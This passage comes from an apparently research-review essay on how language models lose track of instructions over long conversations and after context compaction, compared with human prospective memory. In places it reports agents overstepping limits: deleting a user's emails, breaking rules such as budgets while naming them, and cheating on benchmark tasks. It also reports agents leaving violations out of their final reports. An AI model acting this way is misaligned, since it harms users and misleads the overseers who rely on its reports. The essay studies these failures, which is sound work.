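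The pharmacy could test copying more directly with its closing line. It would make two copies of each conversation in which the ninth reply lacks the line, add the line to that reply in one copy, and have the assistant write the tenth reply in both. If the assistant included the line more often in the edited copies, the earlier lapse must have contributed to the later one, because the copies would otherwise be identical. A third copy could have the line removed from every earlier reply, to check whether repeated lapses have a larger effect than one.

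### When a summary deletes the rule

None of these explanations applies if compaction has removed the rule from the context, because the failure is then forgetting rather than neglect.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how replacing an agent's conversation history with a summary affects its adherence to a rule. In each of nine tasks, the agent had a rule to follow, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and after some other work received a request that would break it. Seven models never broke the rule while it was visible, but broke it in 30% of runs after one deliberately short summary had replaced the history. Three other models then checked 81 of the summaries for the rule. The agents never broke it in the 18 runs whose summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 runs whose summary omitted it.

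A further experiment with GLM-5.1 rules out context length as the cause. The agent never broke the rule when given the full history of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary that left out the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and the violations stopped when Chen added the rule back to the same summary.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. These are the shares of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs for each combination:

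| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Adherence depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted as the agent. GLM looked reliable when it wrote its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half of the runs when it was given a summary by DeepSeek or Claude.

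In the best-known incident of this kind, Summer Yue lost emails to her agent, OpenClaw. She posted about it in February 2026, and Business Insider reported it on 23 February, describing her as Meta AI's alignment director. Yue attributed the loss to compaction, which she said had removed her instruction. Wang and colleagues did not examine her agent, but their inbox experiment used a summarising prompt chosen to match the incident, which makes her explanation plausible.

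Restoring the rule ended the violations in Chen's experiment but only reduced them in the inbox experiment. The rest of the summary may explain the difference. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary omitted the instruction to wait and changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. The restated rule then conflicted with the new description of the task.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary draws on the previous one. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that, in the task with three rules against cheating, the average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. These omissions occurred even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The loss is easy to overlook, since the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus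 4.6 hardly depended on how often compaction occurred. It also does not explain all misconduct, since agents that cheated in these runs began doing so before the first summary.

Keeping rules out of the summarising process is effective. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any rule to a separate list, which they attached to the summary. The list retained over 90% of the rules, and adherence rose from about 54% to 93–96% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%. The pharmacy's closing line may already have this protection. Chen found that violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the software left intact, but rose by 50 percentage points when a user had given the same rule in the conversation.

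### Where the newest models stand

Adherence no longer fades noticeably in every model. GPT-5.4 barely changed under Kruthof's repeated requests, GPT-5.1 recovered from another agent's drift, and GPT Realtime 2 held steady in long calls. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still lost accuracy over 50 turns with a single rule, and Claude Opus 4.6 left rules out of its summaries. No published study appears to have repeated these tests with the flagship models of autumn 2026. The stock-trading simulation would probably be too easy for them, since models from 2025 already showed almost no drift in their own runs.

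Longer tasks would be more informative, but they need adherence checks throughout. An agent that finishes a week's work correctly may have broken a rule on the second day and started following it again on the fourth. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a chatbot with a modified memory had to begin every reply with the letter R. It did so in the first turn, failed in the fourth and succeeded again in the tenth. Comparing only the first and last replies would have missed the lapse.

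### How the time course compares with people's

People who neglect a rule in the laboratory tend to do so early, as in the worst cases that Bhandari and Duncan traced. But the average model in *SEQUOR* started well and became less accurate over dozens of turns. This decline does not closely resemble goal neglect, although Biondo found some later errors that looked more like lapses in watching for a cue.

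Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's adherence dropped early and then leveled off, which looks more like the human pattern. But this happened only when users asked for changes, whereas participants in the goal neglect experiments ignored rules without anyone asking them for something different.

A gradual decline fits prospective memory somewhat better, since a longer wait within the ongoing task made students miss more targets, at least up to a point. In some studies, though, people did better after a longer delay, perhaps because they had reminded themselves. The spoken dialogues in *Audio MultiChallenge* contained something partly similar to these reminders, since each earlier reply that followed the rule was also an example of how to follow it.

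People and models resemble each other most closely in how they behave after an early mistake. Bhandari and Duncan's participants kept repeating their errors, and many models continue a pattern of lapses already in the context. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so a pattern it picks up there exists only in the text. An operator could remove it by editing the earlier replies, whereas Ana would have to unlearn the habit of skipping the allergy question.

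## Which instructions are dropped, and which cues bring them back?

Most experiments on fading adherence average over many kinds of rule, which hides large differences between them. When Mittal added an arithmetic problem to a prompt, the models still avoided commas almost perfectly but often failed to end with a required phrase. The pharmacy's closing line is the kind of rule the models did worst on. These differences also allow a closer comparison with people, because psychologists have studied which intentions people tend to forget.

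### Closing phrases and comma bans

Mittal breaks the results down by kind of rule for prompts with one added arithmetic problem. These are the changes in adherence, in percentage points:

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a set phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Reply in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write only in capitals | −17 | −17 | −22 |
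| Keep to a word limit | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Each figure is based on only six prompts, which every model answered three times with different arithmetic problems. One prompt that fails all three times lowers a model's score by 17 points, which accounts for the whole loss on closing phrases in o4-mini and Llama.

Mittal concludes that rules due at the end of a reply are the most vulnerable and that prohibitions are nearly immune. The proposed reason is that a model can apply a prohibition at every word, whereas a closing phrase is due only after hundreds of words about something else. The results only partly fit this explanation. The rule about capitals also applies to every word, yet all three models broke it more often when they had a problem to solve. A postscript comes at the end of a reply, but in the separate experiment with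 several rules at once, DeepSeek and Llama included a required postscript at least 98% of the time, while o4-mini included it 78% of the time.

The order of the tasks may explain much of the loss. In 44 of the 187 failures that Mittal read, the model wrote the required ending after the first task and then went on to the second, as it did with the rap song that had to end with "Peace!". In these cases the model followed the instruction too early rather than dropping it. A model can misread a rule to reply in JSON in the same way, by putting its first answer in JSON and the arithmetic underneath. Putting the arithmetic first would show how much of the loss comes from task order.

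Prohibitions, meanwhile, can look robust because many replies satisfy them by chance. If a model applies a rule in a share a of its replies, and a share p of the others happen to comply anyway, then

adherence = a + (1 − a) × p

Suppose an added task makes a model go from applying two rules in every reply to applying each in only half. Hardly any replies would end with "Ask our staff before changing a dose" by chance, so adherence to that rule also falls to 50%. But if 80% of replies would avoid a forbidden word even without the ban, adherence to the ban falls only to 90%. *StateWise* (2026), which tests whether models keep following rules that users have withdrawn, allows for this by measuring how often replies comply without the rule and counting only the kinds of rule for which that happens at most 10% of the time.

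How tempting the forbidden word is makes a large difference. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and forbade that word. The model used it anyway in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to say it (a probability below 20%), and in 44% when it had been very likely to (80% or more). The fitted curve is

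probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P))

where P is the probability of the word without the ban. At P = 0.5, the model breaks the ban about 17% of the time. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve, however.

The models evidently suppressed commas, since few essays of several hundred words contain none by chance. But the rule may be easy to follow because it requires no counting or planning. Models may also have practised it, as developers use tests of this kind in training, according to *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A simple split between prohibitions and closing phrases doesn't fit other results well either. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models worse at following both kinds of instruction.

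Mittal goes too far in presenting the contrast as a replication of a human finding that people forget deferred actions more often than continuous ones. A comma ban applies from the first word, and no later event makes it due, so it is not a deferred intention. It is closer to what Uttl calls vigilance, in which the plan stays in mind throughout. People are not especially reliable at vigilance, since they tend to stop watching for a cue when nothing happens for a while. The standard prospective memory task includes no standing prohibition to compare with the deferred action, so there is no matching human result to replicate.

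### Prohibitions in long agent conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, an agent investigates a simulated fault in a web application. Early on, the agent reads a file with eight formatting rules, of which three require something in every response and five forbid something. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checks the report against all eight rules.

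Gamage tested 12 models and gives results for each rule for four of them, with about 30 runs at each length. Gemma 4 31B kept every rule in the basic version of the test. The other three models did so much less reliably. These are the shares of reports that kept each rule at turn 5 and at turn 25:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
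| Include the incident number | 100% to 100% | 37% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% to 100% | 43% to 87% | 47% to 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% to 20% | 77% to 63% | 60% to 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% to 53% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 93% |
| No headers | 100% to 87% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| No first person | 100% to 97% | 100% to 97% | 100% to 93% |
| No "however" | 100% to 100% | 100% to 97% | 100% to 100% |

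Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist, but most of the effect comes from the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Most of the prohibitions hardly faded. Models readily use bullet points in technical reports, so of the five banned items, these were probably the one the models were most likely to produce by default. Rana's result suggests that the ban on them should therefore fail most often. The ban on "however" held, much like the bans on words and commas in Mittal's experiment.

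The two studies' findings about endings also partly agree. Qwen always included the opening label, but it included the audit tag in fewer than half of its reports at every conversation length. Nemotron was also unreliable with the tag but did better in longer conversations, so neither model declined steadily as conversations grew longer.

Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the pattern, because models kept a hard requirement (the incident number) and broke a hard prohibition (the bullet points). However, Gamage assigned these difficulty ratings without measuring them, and copying a number isn't obviously hard. Copying from earlier replies better explains part of the gap. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model an example of following the rule to copy, but each lapse into bullet points gives it an example of breaking one. Gamage accepts that the experiment can't distinguish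 this copying from a loss of attention to the original file.

Distance from the rule seems to matter less when models cannot accumulate their own lapses. Xu and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which a different model had written the earlier replies, and each wrote only the last reply. The models broke rules from early turns no more often than rules from recent turns. Ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn ones, though even the ten-turn conversations were shorter than Gamage's longest.

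Spending limits are a different case, because agents often remember them and exceed them anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer. When the user stated a harmless constraint such as a budget, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 61.0% of runs at one setting and 38.5% at another. In over 60% of these violations, the agent named the limit in its final message and said it had booked anyway. Lee and colleagues, however, found that agents' final reports often didn't mention that they had broken a workplace rule.

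### Cues that point back to the instruction

TriggerBench shows how much the wording of a cue can matter. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still gave about 90% of the reminders about personal rules. The cues for these reminders usually echo the rule, as the request for sushi did. GPT-4o's average over all reminder types was below 40%, so the other types must have averaged below about 20%.

Zhang and colleagues also provide a measure of how strongly each cue points to the earlier remark. They used a search program that represents the meaning of each turn as a list of numbers and retrieves the six turns closest to the user's latest message. The table shows how often this search found the remark in the original conversations, which average about 16 turns:

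| Type | Cues that share no significant word with the remark | Found from the cue alone | Found when another request follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rules | 5% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| State tracking | Over 94% | 72.2% | 24.1% |
| Time | Over 94% | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| Interrupted tasks | Over 94% | 100% | 91.1% |
| Software security | 58% | 100% | 100% |

Six turns picked at random from 16 would include the remark more than a third of the time, so the figures for cues about time are not impressive. When the cue comes with another request, the figures fall below chance because the search returns material related to that request instead. A language model does not search its context in this way, but it lost many reminders under the same conditions.

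Shared words can't be the whole explanation. Cues for interrupted tasks almost never repeat a word from the remark, yet GPT-4.1 gave 96% of those reminders in the original conversations. At 40,000 tokens it gave 73%, compared with 90% for personal rules, so repeated words may matter more in longer conversations. Personal rules also give the model a clearer reason to speak up, because the user is asking for something that violates a policy they stated, rather than just mentioning where a cello is.

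The cues in TriggerBench vary in how closely they relate to the intention, which is different from how focal they are. People detect focal cues well, but whether a cue is focal depends on the person's ongoing task. A model processes every word of the user's message whatever the task, so "I've arrived" is hardly less focal than the request for sushi. To test the effect of relatedness properly, researchers would have to keep the remark about the cello and change only the cue, for example from "I've arrived" to "I've arrived at my cello lesson".

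### Instructions tied to a time

If the pharmacist tells the assistant to mention the early closing time from four o'clock onwards, the assistant needs to know the time. A language model has no internal clock, so it can tell the time only if a message or a tool provides it. An ordinary chatbot also writes nothing until someone sends it a message.

TriggerBench timestamps its messages, so its scenarios mainly test whether the model connects a time with an earlier remark. In one conversation about photography, the user mentions an anniversary toast at 4:45 pm and later, while organising camera files, asks what time it is. Such scenarios were among the hardest for GPT-4.1, even when users had explicitly asked for a reminder.

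PM-Bench also tests whether agents think to check the time. Liu and Gabriel hide the clock, along with sources such as email and a bank balance, until the agent asks to see them. The eight models together did so only 106 times in 640 steps. They carried out 46.4% of the actions that required the clock, but only 0 to 12.5% of those that depended on each of the other hidden sources. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed an errand because it never checked whether the library had a book ready.

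People did much better in the experiment by Laera and colleagues, where they carried out a time-based intention on at least 96% of occasions and checked the clock more often as the time to act approached. But they had only one action to repeat every two minutes, while the agents had a week of errands. The agents, unlike the people, had the advantage of seeing a menu of possible actions at every step, with entries as explicit as "Take antibiotic at breakfast" mixed with others that were not due.

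Checking more often does not solve the problem by itself. In one version, three extra agents suggested what to check, and checks rose from 106 to 1,661. The share of clock-based actions carried out rose to about 60%, but the average score fell from 60.0% to 45.2% because the agents did worse at other things. They carried out only 45.2% of the actions whose cues were in plain sight.

### Reminders nobody needs

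A model that warns at every opportunity will rarely miss a warning that is due. TriggerBench tests for unnecessary warnings with 289 conversations that need no reminder. In some, the problem has already gone away, as when the user says the driver has just reminded them about the cello. In others, the request is within the rules, such as a 30-dollar order under a 50-dollar limit.

GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort gave 98.16% of the reminders that were due, but it stayed silent in only 43.94% of the conversations where none was needed. GPT-4o was more cautious and missed far more. A standard measure from psychology, d′, helps to separate caution from the ability to tell the two situations apart:

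d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here, z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the model cannot distinguish the two situations at all. The values below follow from the results that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Model | Reminded when due | Silent when not due | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 82.7% | 1.3 |
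| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 92.8% | 62.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 89.8% | 42.9% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 43.9% | 1.9 |

These values are rough, because the scenarios about time and interrupted tasks have no version without a reminder. Still, they suggest that GPT-5.2 without reasoning was no better than GPT-4o at detecting when a reminder was due, only more likely to give one. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 did get better at this, giving more of the reminders that were due without adding false alarms.

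Instructions about vigilance mostly changed how readily a model spoke. The "hyper-vigilant" prompt raised GPT-4o's reminder rate from 60% to 88%, but lowered its rate of correct silence from 88.3% to 53.3%. Its sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from about 1.4 to 1.3.

The conversations in which the problem has gone away most closely match human commission errors, since the old cue returns although the action is no longer needed. If-then plans help people remember, but people also made more commission errors after forming them. GPT-4.1 may show a similar pattern. When the user had explicitly asked for a reminder about an object or setting, it gave every reminder that was due, but the rate at which it correctly stayed silent fell from 82.4% to 73.2%, a difference of only about ten conversations.

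The rates aren't comparable, because participants in the human experiments know that the intention is finished and that responding is a mistake, while GPT-5.2 had instructions to look out for things the user might forget. A second reminder about a cello also does little harm. The false alarms in PM-Bench are more serious, because the agents take actions instead of giving advice. About a third of the actions they chose were not due at the time.

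### Did a reminder restore the models' adherence?

Reminders usually improve people's prospective memory if they include the part people find difficult. Mittal tested whether they also help models, using new prompts that opened with the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", then gave the task, and ended by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. Adherence rose to between 90 and 100%, and Mittal credits the reminder with restoring it.

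However, the prompts differed in a more important way. The original ones contained two jobs, such as writing a song and solving an arithmetic problem. For the version with the reminder, Mittal kept only the rule from the song prompt and dropped the song itself. The replies became much shorter as a result:

| Task | Adherence, original prompts | Adherence, reminder prompts | Average reply, original (tokens) | Average reply, reminder (tokens) |
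|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | 82–88% | 92–93% | 558 | 248 |
| Exam question | 77–86% | 92–95% | 610 | 308 |
| One arithmetic problem | 79–84% | 90–95% | 624 | 317 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71–84% | 96–100% | 977 | 644 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 67–72% | 93–100% | 1,150 | 993 |
| News summary | 78–87% | 98–100% | 629 | 324 |

When only one task remains, the rule also clearly covers the whole reply, and a closing phrase can no longer end up in the middle. Adherence was even higher than for the original writing tasks with nothing added (86 to 89%), which would not be expected if the reminder only undid the effect of the extra work. Length alone can't explain the gain, because adherence rose by over 25 points with five arithmetic problems although the replies were only 14% shorter. But the writing task had also been removed from those prompts.

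Mittal's experiment with several rules tests the closing reminder more fairly, because half of the prompts included it and the design was otherwise the same. The reminder raised the share of replies that followed all the rules by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. These figures are averages over groups of only ten prompts, and in some groups the reminder appeared to reduce adherence. It may work better for a single rule. With one rule and three arithmetic problems, the reminder raised adherence from 94% to 100% for o4-mini and from 80% to 90% for DeepSeek, while Llama was already at 100%.

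Telling a model that its formatting instructions are important and must all be followed is more like telling people that an intention is important than like the reminders that helped them. It doesn't repeat the rule, and it comes before the model starts writing, when a closing phrase may still be hundreds of tokens away.

PM-Bench compares a general reminder with a more specific one. The general reminder was a message every 30 simulated minutes encouraging the agents to check for new information. For the specific one, the agents kept their own list of up to five intentions, each with the time or event that would make it due. The general reminder helped the agents find more hidden cues, but the number of actions taken when they weren't due rose from 199 to 489 across the eight models, and the average score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%. With the list, there were 134 such actions and the average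 score was 62.8%.

The highest average, 65.1%, came from letting agents decide whether to receive the regular messages. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with this option. But much of the gain came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. For the other seven models, the list had a slightly higher average, 65.0% compared with 64.1%. Liu and Gabriel ran each combination only once, so these small differences may be due to chance.

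## Are the causes in people and models alike?

A written list of intentions helps both people and agents, but perhaps for different reasons. Ben's note would remind him of something he would otherwise have to remember unaided, whereas an agent's list repeats text the agent could already read. To find out whether the reasons differ, researchers have to look inside the model, change what they find there and see whether its behaviour changes.

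### The case for a shared cause and the case against

Most explanations of the human lapses involve a limited capacity. Duncan's task model can hold only a limited number of rules, and the monitoring in Smith's theory takes attention from the ongoing task. Brain imaging adds a likely location, a network of frontal and parietal regions that becomes active in many kinds of demanding task. Duncan's group thinks this network builds and maintains the task model, which would explain why some patients with frontal damage recite a rule while breaking it.

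Passages of text compete for a transformer's limited attention weight much as rules compete in a person's task model. In both cases, a requirement can be available but too weak to determine what happens next. This similarity is the best reason to suspect a shared cause.

But the resemblance is fairly abstract. Ana has to keep her rule in mind, while the pharmacy's chat assistant can always read its rule. A model also has many attention heads, each computing new weights at every token, so one head can attend to the closing line while others attend to the text about hay fever.

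Models also have no established counterpart to the frontal network. The nearest candidate is the attention heads that carry a model's next sub-goal, but no published study appears to have shown that disabling them stops a model from following rules it can still recite.

### Does an instruction fade inside the model?

The simplest proposed cause is that attention spreads over more and more text. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's trace disappears. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by exactly the same text, and compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. Since the later text was identical, any difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as a power of t, the number of tokens since the prompt:

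size of trace ∝ t^(−α)

If a model attended equally to every token, the prompt's share of attention would shrink with α = 1, so ten times as much text would leave a tenth of that share. In the deeper layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the trace.

Xiang's prompts were mostly ordinary sentences, many of them from Wikipedia, and the text that followed was unrelated. Keeping track of such a sentence is of little use to a model, whereas the pharmacy's rule applies at the end of every reply. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the ones in these measurements had not been trained to follow instructions. Xiang proved that the trace must eventually vanish in a broad class of transformers, but the bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths tested.

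Changing the attention gives better evidence than measuring the trace. If an instruction has a share w of a head's attention, and researchers add b to the score of each of its tokens, its new share is

w × e^b / (w × e^b + 1 − w)

A boost of b = 2.3 would raise an instruction's share of the attention from 1% to about 9%. Xiang used a boost that grew with the length of the text, to offset the dilution. In the deepest layer measured in a 160-million-parameter model, this boost reduced α from 0.65 to 0.25. Applying the same boost to a stretch of the later text instead reduced α only to 0.53, so the effect came largely from attention to the prompt itself.

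Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to answer only in French for 2,048 tokens. A weaker boost raised the share of samples written entirely in French to 94%, from 31% without it. Guardieiro and Khare (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, applied a constant boost to the instruction in every layer and head. Over 15 tasks, this did at least as well as prompting alone or earlier methods of steering a model.

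Attention to an instruction therefore affects adherence, but this doesn't show that adherence fades in ordinary conversations because attention is lost. Strengthening an instruction might help whatever had weakened it. In one of Xiang's comparisons, a slightly larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations without a boost, 84 to 91% with a growing boost, and 84 to 88% with a constant boost of the same average strength. If dilution were the main cause, the growing boost should have had a clear advantage over the constant one. The similar results give some reason to doubt this, though 32 conversations per version are too few to rule out such an advantage.

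The boosts also had side effects, a little like the slowing that monitoring causes in people. At the strength that kept the small model in French, a boost made the 160-million-parameter model about 3% worse at predicting unrelated text (as measured by perplexity). In long single replies, the larger French-speaking model also wrote about its instruction more often. The share of replies that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this text was filler after the story had ended.

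Xiang also found that attention weights alone are a poor measure of how much information from a prompt a model retains. Trained models put a lot of weight on the first token and on punctuation, which carry little of the prompt's content. This weakens the earliest evidence for attention decay, which was a drop in attention to the system prompt that Li and colleagues saw in one attention head. It also means an instruction could lose its influence while keeping its share of attention.

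### Present in the model, absent from the reply

Mittal proposes instead that the model's hidden states "become dominated by task-relevant representations" during a demanding task, so the formatting rule has less influence on the next word. If so, the rule's trace in the hidden states should be weaker after hard tasks than after easy ones, and weaker when a reply breaks the rule than when it follows it. Mittal did not test either prediction.

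The nearest test of the second prediction comes from robotics. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies world action models, which predict what a robot will see as well as choosing its actions. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the target of an instruction from the model's hidden states at the first image, before the robot had moved. They then let the model attempt each of 36 instructions 20 times. The model succeeded more often on instructions whose target the probe read more accurately. That fits the idea that a weak trace leads to failure, but the instructions competed with no second task, so the experiment did not test the effect of load.

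In other cases the model has the information but doesn't use it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) examines whether models call a tool when they need one. Probes could often predict from the hidden states whether a tool was necessary, but the models' choices frequently didn't match. This pattern is close to goal neglect, although the need for a tool isn't an instruction. Menon and colleagues saw something similar in their trading agents, which often wrote messages consistent with the goal but made investments that departed from it.

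A probe can also miss information that a model has. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used probes to predict which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, only 6.4 percentage points better than always guessing the usual answer for each ingredient. Asking the model gave more accurate predictions than any probe. So if a probe can't find the pharmacy's rule in the hidden states, the rule may still be there in a form that the probe can't detect.

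Activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another, avoids some of these problems. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* applies it to Qwen3 models that followed a rule with reasoning switched off but broke it with reasoning switched on, or the reverse. The experiment recorded the model's activity while it read the prompt in the successful mode, then inserted that activity into the failing run, one layer and component at a time. At least one patch restored adherence in 52% of 156 failures on rules about exact form, such as avoiding commas, and in 31% of 59 failures on rules that need planning, such as reaching a certain length.

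Some failures can therefore be reversed before the model starts writing. But the inserted activity contains more than the rule. It may also carry the signal that switches reasoning on or off, so the patch could work by making the model behave as if it were in the other mode. The result shows that what happens while the model reads the prompt matters, but not that a faint trace of the rule caused the failures.

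The same study examined what the models wrote while reasoning. How directly they discussed a planning rule had almost no correlation with whether their reply followed it (about .02). The discussion was most direct in the 39 cases where reasoning had turned a success into a failure, so the models evidently hadn't overlooked the rule in those cases. This pattern may arise because harder rules both prompt more discussion and cause more failures.

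None of this tests Mittal's hypothesis directly, but the pharmacy's assistant would allow a simple test. Researchers could train a probe to detect, from the hidden states at the end of an answer, whether the system prompt had contained the closing-line rule, then compare its accuracy on easy and hard questions with equally long answers. If Mittal is right, the probe should be less accurate after hard questions, and strengthening the rule's trace at that point should bring the closing line back.

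### Training and imitation

The model may also drop an instruction because training has led it to prioritize something else. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation for TriggerBench, where models gave far fewer reminders when the cue came with another request. They call it an instruction-following bias, in which the model puts the visible request ahead of the earlier remark. This is plausible, since developers train chatbots largely to answer the latest message well.

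One of their results supports priority over capacity as the explanation. When a user had put work aside and then finished the interruption, GPT-4.1 reminded them of the unfinished work in 96.4% of conversations, but in only 23.2% if they also asked for something else. The second figure rose to 73.2% when the user had requested a reminder beforehand, although the model had just as much to do. Because the request also made the unfinished work more prominent, and Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the training of any model, the cause of the bias remains a guess.

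Training can change how firmly an instruction registers. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, 10,000 further training steps on following instructions made the target easier to read from a model's hidden states, though its architecture stayed the same. In Xiang's smallest model, training on ordinary text roughly doubled the rate of fading in the deepest layer measured, from an α of 0.36 to 0.66. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a prompt fades. Isolating the effect that Zhang and colleagues propose would require training two copies of one model on the same conversations and rewarding only one for acting on earlier remarks.

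Imitation has better support, because several of the experiments on long conversations changed the earlier replies without changing the instruction. Other researchers have proposed the same idea. *Agent Drift* (2026) includes it among three explanations for why agents get worse over long tasks, and gives the example of one needlessly wordy reply that sets a precedent for the next. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that a model's inferences about a user stay in the conversation and the model bases further inferences on them.

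A model can also keep following an instruction by imitating the text already on the page. Xiang let models write freely after a prompt, then had a classifier try to identify the prompt from a short window of the resulting text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer tell apart prompts that differed in detail, phrasing or genre, but it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time. Inside the model, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word, so the text stayed in French, for example, mostly because the preceding text was in French.

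Ana's habit of skipping the allergy question has a similar effect, but the habit is a change in her rather than in what she reads.

### Large memory and weak control

Psychologists connect goal neglect with executive functions, the abilities that people use to hold information in mind, resist distraction and switch between rules. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave standard tests of these abilities to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, using 30 versions of the instructions. The human figures are approximate:

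| Test | What it requires | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeat 50 digits | 99 to 100% | 0% |
| Backward digit span | Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0 to 83% | 0% |
| Operation span | Remember numbers while checking sums | 92 to 99% | 53% |
| Reading span | Remember words while judging sentences | 66 to 98% | 48% |
| 3-back | Say whether a symbol matches the one three places earlier | 67 to 85% | 75% |
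| Flanker, conflicting letters | Respond to the middle letter and ignore the others | 40 to 60% | 93 to 96% |
| Card sorting | Work out a sorting rule that changes without warning | 12 to 32% | 77% |

The models did much better than people on most of the memory tests and much worse on the last two. If the memory scores measure the same thing in models as in people, the models have a large working memory but weak control, roughly as one would expect of someone who can recite a rule but fails to follow it.

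The digit span compares two different abilities, though. People hear each digit once and have to retain it, while a model can look back at the whole list and copy it. A person with the list on paper could also repeat 50 digits. The models' advantage shrank when the task required more than copying, which makes the comparison fairer. Even the models' modest 3-back scores may have a different cause from people's. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang suspect that the attention mechanism itself limits the scores, and they trained small transformers on the task to test this.

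The low flanker scores may not reflect distraction either. In a string such as CCCBCCC, a person sees the middle letter at a glance, but a model receives a sequence of tokens and has to work out which position is the middle. When all the letters call for the same response, it can answer correctly without finding the middle. One reasoning model's output included the possibility that the middle letter was the third in the sequence, which suggests trouble finding the target rather than ignoring its neighbours.

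Card sorting is also a doubtful match for goal neglect. Unlike preschool children, the models rarely kept sorting by the old rule. With instructions like those given to people, Llama-3.1-70B followed the previous rule on 4% of trials and made other errors on 65%. Most of the models did about as well as they would have by picking one of the three rules at random, so they had apparently never found the rule they were supposed to follow. Advice on strategy helped some of them, but none scored above 52%.

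The Stroop task is a better comparison, since psychologists have used it to study goal neglect and the rule is explicit from the start. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, asked leading models to name the ink colours of lists of colour words and found that they failed as the lists grew longer. In PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test*, Patel divides human attention into three systems, for staying alert, directing attention and exercising executive control. Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack executive control.

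The models' behaviour doesn't show that their architecture makes control impossible. If it did make control impossible, changing only how a model uses the architecture shouldn't help much. Yet de Langis and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason answered 91.0% of the conflicting flanker strings correctly, compared with 47.1% for the ordinary version, which has the same architecture. Reasoning helped much less with card sorting, where the model sometimes reached a limit of 30,000 tokens without giving an answer. Writing out intermediate steps can evidently substitute for control in a short task, but it takes hundreds or thousands of tokens to do what a person does in half a second.

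All these models are now old, and Llama-3.1-8B was small even when it was released. The results are evidence that memory and control can fail separately in language models, but they don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

### Do abler models neglect less?

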